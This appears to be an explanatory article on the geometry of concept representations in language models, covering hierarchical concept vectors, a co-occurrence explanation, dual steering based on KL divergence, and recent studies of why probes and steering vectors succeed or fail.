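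Real categories avoid this because their words share a component that will be present in two different samples. So this control does separate real categories from arbitrary ones, but mostly because of that shared component, which the test on held-out words had already shown. The right angle also means that mammal words are, on average, neither more nor less "animal" than other animal words. This is not automatic for real words, since the angles in Gemma are clearly not right angles without whitening.

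The most convincing control gives strong evidence that the arrangement reflects meaning. In Gemma, categories with the same parent, such as *bird* and *mammal*, have similar vectors. Set inclusion cannot explain this, since neither category contains the other, and chance would make the two vectors nearly perpendicular. Shuffling removed the similarity between siblings but not the similarity between parents and children.

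The similarity between sibling concepts in Gemma does not clearly support Theorem 8. Park et al. reason that *bird* and *mammal* should be similar because both contain the *animal* vector. But in the six-token example, a and b also share a parent, yet they are perpendicular. Their remaining parts point away from each other just enough to cancel the similarity from the shared part. Theorem 8 therefore allows siblings to have zero cosine similarity, and their similarity in Gemma is an additional fact about that model.

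### Should joy be the opposite of sadness?

The critics also tested emotions in an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and reported that words for joy, such as "mirth" and "bliss", had values around zero on the axis for sadness. They argue there and in the December post that these values should be negative, because joy and sadness are opposites. They also argue that if a transformation makes opposites look perpendicular, one can no longer steer in both directions.

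Under Theorem 4, though, zero is the right answer, because the theorem gives the same value to every word outside the category *sadness*. "Bliss" should therefore score no lower than "toaster". The opposition appears when we subtract one vector from the other. If the vectors for joy and sadness are perpendicular and both have length b, then ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness has a dot product of b² with joy words, −b² with sadness words and 0 with "toaster". Adding this difference steers the model towards joy, and subtracting it steers the model towards sadness.

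The objection does show that the concept must be specified precisely. Subtracting the vector for "is sad" makes sad words less likely but doesn't change how likely "bliss" is relative to "toaster". Making a text more cheerful requires the contrast between sadness and joy. The critics' intuition applies to that contrast, but their plot shows the single category.

### An explanation from word co-occurrence

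A paper from May 2026 offers a third view, on which the geometry is real but has a simpler cause than the one that Park et al. propose. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. They measure the association between words i and j by

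M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words near each other and P_i and P_j are their individual probabilities. M_ij is zero if the words appear together no more often than chance would predict. In text from Wikipedia, the association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy. On the fitted curve it is about 0.17 for words two steps apart, such as "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for words four steps apart, such as "bird" and "flower".

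Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, produces vectors that depend almost entirely on such associations. Nava and Wyart prove that if the association between two words depends only on their distance in an idealized tree, and shrinks as that distance grows, the main axes of the vectors separate the categories from coarse to fine. In their example, one axis separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They then sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet. Both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the predicted axes much better than shuffled vectors did. The match in Gemma also held without whitening, so whitening cannot have created it.

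They also repeated the right-angle test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve of word associations. The child-minus-parent vectors were again nearly perpendicular to the parents, though not exactly, even without noise. (The main comparison was again with random parents, but an appendix adds shuffled vectors.) This weakens the case for the causal theory in particular. Park et al. derive right angles from the assumption that each concept has a vector that steers cleanly, but the artificial vectors form near-right angles without any steering requirement, so such angles are poor evidence that a model's concept vectors steer cleanly.

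Nava and Wyart conclude that the organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it", which is more than they have shown. Their theory covers word2vec-style vectors, and they acknowledge that extending it to the training of transformers, the kind of network behind language models, remains a challenge. The two explanations can also both be true, since a model has to learn which words go together to predict the next word well.

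### Longer names, middle layers and circles

All of these tests use single tokens and mostly the model's final layer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked at the middle layers of four models and included multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth". For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the model's representation of a child to that of its parent, such as from Osaka to Japan. They tested the maps on branches not used for fitting, such as Asia and Africa after fitting on the other continents.

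In Llama 3.1 8B, the method picked the right parent for 52% of research topics and 93% of organizations, with places, people and organisms in between. Editing the representation made the intended new parent more likely than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. One edit made the model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan, but another failed to make it identify LeBron James as a tennis player. The method worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. Maps from one domain often identified parents in another, but were much worse at changing the model's answers there. So hierarchies are partly linear in the middle layers too, although Sakata and colleagues did not test whether the right angles of Theorem 8 occur there.

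Some concepts have an order that a simplex doesn't represent. "Small", "medium" and "large" might naturally lie on a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a circle for the days of the week, which needs only two dimensions, while a simplex with seven corners needs six.

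## Can one concept be changed while the rest stays the same?

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a good reason to doubt that we have found where a model represents truthfulness when adding a vector there makes its answers more truthful. The paper repeats a well-known experiment on Alpaca-7B, a small open model with 1,024 attention heads (the components that move information between words). The experiment uses probes to find the 16 heads that best separate true answers from false ones, then adds a steering vector at each. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, steering worked much better at these 16 heads than at random ones.

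But the steering vectors came from the same data as the choice of heads, so the random heads may have received worse vectors. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, using a method normally used to fine-tune whole models on preferred answers. The trained edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but edits at random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough on their own, although the probes were not especially accurate at any of the five.

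The trained edits are more flexible than a steering vector because their strength depends on the input. They may therefore create truthful behaviour at a head that had little to do with it before. If so, an edit's success is not evidence that the head already represented truthfulness. The 16 chosen heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may still have some special link to what the model knows.

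### Logit differences are not probabilities

In their 2026 paper, Park and colleagues concede that methods based on linear representations are "often brittle". They also object to the logit differences they used to judge steering in 2024, and an example shows why.

Suppose a model completing "He is my" gives "father" a probability of 0.5, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.4. We want to steer it from male to female.

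| | father | mother | friend | mother-to-father odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Multiply only the weight of "mother" by 25 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Intended result | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 5 |

Both changes raise the odds of "mother" against "father" from 0.2 to 5. The first leaves the logit difference between "father" and "friend" unchanged, but "friend" loses most of its probability. A test on logit differences would not detect this. To keep "friend" at 0.4, "father" has to become less likely relative to "friend", so the logit difference between them should change.

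### A distance based on predictions

Park and colleagues propose to call two context embeddings close if they lead to similar predictions. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

Here P and Q are two sets of next-token probabilities, and the sum runs over all tokens y. The divergence is zero only if P and Q are the same. In the example, the divergence from the starting probabilities is 0.90 to the first result and 0.64 to the intended one. Information geometry is the study of probability distributions with distances of this kind. In *The Geometry of Representations in Artificial Intelligence*, the abstract of a June talk, Veitch (2026) says information geometry has "an important role" in how models represent meaning.

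In this geometry, each context embedding λ also has a dual coordinate:

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y)

The dual coordinates of a context embedding are the model's expected unembedding vector, the average of all the word vectors weighted by each word's current probability. A straight line between two context embeddings is usually curved in dual coordinates, so there are two ways to go from one context to another.

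Suppose that one context gives "Paris" 0.80, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.19, and another gives the same probabilities with the two cities swapped. The midpoint of the context embeddings gives "the" 0.52 and each city 0.24. Averaging the embeddings averages the scores, which penalizes any word that either context makes unlikely and favours what the two contexts share. The midpoint of the dual coordinates gives a mixture, with about 0.40 for each city and 0.19 for "the". A real model has far more tokens than dimensions and often can't produce the exact mixture, so the dual midpoint is then the closest prediction it can make. Park and colleagues saw the same contrast in an image model, where a picture of a black-and-white dog became much more likely halfway between the embeddings for "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end.

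### Adding the probe in the right space

Ordinary steering adds a multiple of a probe β to the context embedding. Park and colleagues call this a "type mismatch". We multiply a probe by λ to get a score, just as we do with an unembedding vector, so β belongs in word space. Dual steering adds it there:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ_0) + tβ

This matters because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. If we stretch word space and compensate in context space, the probe stretches along with the word vectors. Dual steering therefore gives the same predictions as before, but adding β to λ gives different ones.

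A model with three words reproduces the table above. Let father = (0, 0), mother = (1, 0) and friend = (0, 1). The probe β = (1, 0) gives exactly the log-odds of "mother" against "father", and φ(λ) consists of the probabilities of "mother" and "friend", in that order. We start at φ(λ) = (0.1, 0.4). Adding 0.4β to this dual coordinate gives (0.5, 0.4), which raises the probability of "mother" and keeps that of "friend" at 0.4, as intended. We need to add about 3.2β to λ to reach the same odds of "mother" against "father", which multiplies the unnormalized weight of "mother" by 25 and lowers the probability of "friend" to 0.12.

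The dual steering theorem generalizes this example under two assumptions:

- The probe is valid, so P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b) for every λ, where σ converts log-odds to a probability and b is a constant.
- The distribution is concept-factorizable, meaning that the concept has the same odds in every counterfactual pair. If "mother" is five times as likely as "father", "aunt" must be five times as likely as "uncle".

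Of all the context embeddings with a given target probe score, the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original lies on the dual steering path, provided that such a minimum exists. This embedding also produces the least off-target change. Park and colleagues measure off-target change by treating "father" and "mother" as one item and "friend" as another, then comparing the probabilities of these items before and after steering.

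The proof splits the divergence into two terms:

KL(total) = (initial probability of the pairs) × KL(concept) + KL(off-target)

Fixing the probe score also fixes the concept term, so minimizing the total minimizes the off-target term. In the example, the concept term is 0.64 for both ordinary and dual steering, but only ordinary steering adds off-target change, of 0.26.

Together, the assumptions make the log-odds within every pair equal to the probe's log-odds, which is possible only if every pair differs by the same vector, β. Even the looser 2024 requirement that the differences be parallel held only roughly in LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues found that the probe assumption fails in practice, because embeddings on the dual steering path usually had a lower concept probability than natural contexts with the same probe score.

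### Recomputing the direction at every step

It is hard to compute which λ belongs to a given dual coordinate, and for some values there is none, because an average of word vectors cannot lie outside the region between them. The algorithm therefore moves λ in small steps:

1. Compute Cov[γ | λ], the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, weighted by their current probabilities.
2. Solve (Cov[γ | λ] + αI)v = β for v, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small number (0.005 in the tests).
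3. Move λ a short distance along v, then repeat.

A small change Δλ shifts the dual coordinate by about Cov[γ | λ]Δλ, so solving for v gives a step that shifts the dual coordinate along β. The term αI handles contexts in which the model is almost certain. If only "father" and "uncle" have non-negligible probability, the weighted word vectors hardly vary in the direction of "mother", and the equation without αI has no solution. With αI, the first steps spread the probability over more words until the concept can change.

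At λ = 0, every token has the same probability, so Cov[γ | λ] equals Cov(γ), the covariance over the whole vocabulary. Without the αI term, the first step follows Cov(γ)⁻¹β, the same direction that the 2024 causal inner product gives. The older method therefore steers every context as if all tokens were equally likely to come next.

In the three-word model, this fixed direction is (2, 1). The dual steering direction starts at (6, 1) and turns to (6, 5) by the time the odds reach 5. The table shows the probability of "friend", which should stay at 0.40.

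| Mother-to-father odds | 0.2 (start) | 1 | 5 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the probe to λ | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Add the fixed 2024 direction | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Dual steering | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The fixed direction does much better than the raw probe, but it still drifts. (That it returns to exactly 0.40 at odds of 5 is a coincidence of these numbers.)

### The tests on Gemma and MetaCLIP

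Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google language model, and MetaCLIP-2, a Meta model that matches captions to pictures. MetaCLIP-2 also uses softmax, with pictures in place of tokens. In Gemma they steered verbs towards the third person, the "-ing" form and the past tense, and English words towards French. In MetaCLIP-2 the concepts included blue⇒red for AI-generated pictures of shapes and dog⇒cat for photographs. To build each probe, they averaged either the context embeddings or their dual coordinates over contexts with the target value, then subtracted the same average over contexts with the starting value.

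They tracked three off-target measures as the target concept became more likely. The total probability of the counterfactual pairs should stay constant. The KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering should stay low, and the ranking of the off-target items should change little.

Dual steering generally did better on all three. In one Gemma context, which ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary steering towards the third person temporarily put a lot of probability on "to", while dual steering moved probability directly from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains". In MetaCLIP-2, ordinary steering from "a photo of one cat" towards dogs temporarily made a picture of both a cat and a dog the best match.

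Ordinary steering did nearly as well when the total probability of the pairs stayed roughly constant anyway, for instance because the pairs already had almost all the probability. This often happened with probes built from context embeddings, which makes sense because a difference between context embeddings belongs in context space. Even then, the ranking of off-target items could shift considerably.

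The comparison leaves out the fixed direction from 2024, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from recomputing the direction at every step and how much from using a covariance matrix at all. For Gemma, Park and colleagues also chose contexts where the three most likely tokens already expressed the concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7, so the tests don't cover contexts where the concept is barely relevant.

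Most importantly, they steered only the final layer and looked only at the next token, whereas people usually steer a middle layer and let the model write a whole reply. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to earlier layers. They estimate how a small change in a middle layer will alter the final prediction, then choose the change that moves the concept with the least KL divergence. On the same three verb forms, a version without this correction caused about 1.8 times as much off-target divergence in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much in Qwen3-8B (medians for early and middle layers). About three quarters of the way through both models, the difference was no longer significant. These results are encouraging for the geometry, but they come from verb forms, which are very different from concepts such as truthfulness.

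### Do probes and steering vectors act on concepts?

Dual steering starts from a given probe, but an accurate probe can be a poor guide to steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions, from the one that separates two classes of text as cleanly as possible to the difference between the class means. They held side effects on unrelated text fixed. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. This fits the view that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of vector.

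Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a larger gap between detection and control in Gemma 2 2B. The model's activations perfectly separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones. Adding the difference between the two groups' average activations was meant to make the model decline to answer, but it made the model invent more answers. For output format, however, one direction both detected the format and changed it. They also report that the directions for detection and refusal are nearly perpendicular, but this matters less, because angles depend on the coordinates and, in their results, did not predict whether a behaviour was steerable.

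Part of the explanation may be that the right direction depends on the context. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) split the effect of a small steering step into three factors. Capacity is how strongly the output reacts to movement in that direction, responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for the concept, and alignment is whether the movement favours the concept's words. Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make a vector suppress its own concept. The best direction for one concept also varied greatly between contexts, which supports recomputing the direction, as dual steering does. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, steering improved by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy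 fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Some behaviours may not have a single direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 and found that steering was more reliable when the example pairs used to compute a vector differed in similar directions, much as the 2024 theory requires of word pairs. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in the most common type of failure, which accounted for 30% to 90% of cases, the prompt's activation already pointed away from the steering direction before steering.

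A vector can steer a model well without being the one the model uses. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out that some directions have no effect on later layers, so adding them to a steering vector doesn't change what it does. They tested five traits in two models and found that adding random perpendicular vectors made little difference. In one case, two sentiment vectors more than 120 degrees apart produced similar scores. The experiment is weaker than the argument, because two vectors that barely affected sentiment would also produce similar scores.

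In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) doubt that probes for correctness, bias and safety track those concepts at all. They argue that such probes mostly track how likely an answer is under the model. To test this, they trained probes to pick which of two *wrong* answers was likelier under the model. On a set of science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B then picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a baseline that ranked answers by average log-probability per token. In Gemma-3-4B, a steering vector built from the differences between correct and wrong answers favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when it was wrong.

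This problem is serious for correctness or safety, but less so for "king" and "queen", where we can read the concept's value from the word itself. Dual steering does not solve it. If a probe for correctness actually tracks the model's confidence, dual steering will at best change that confidence with few side effects.
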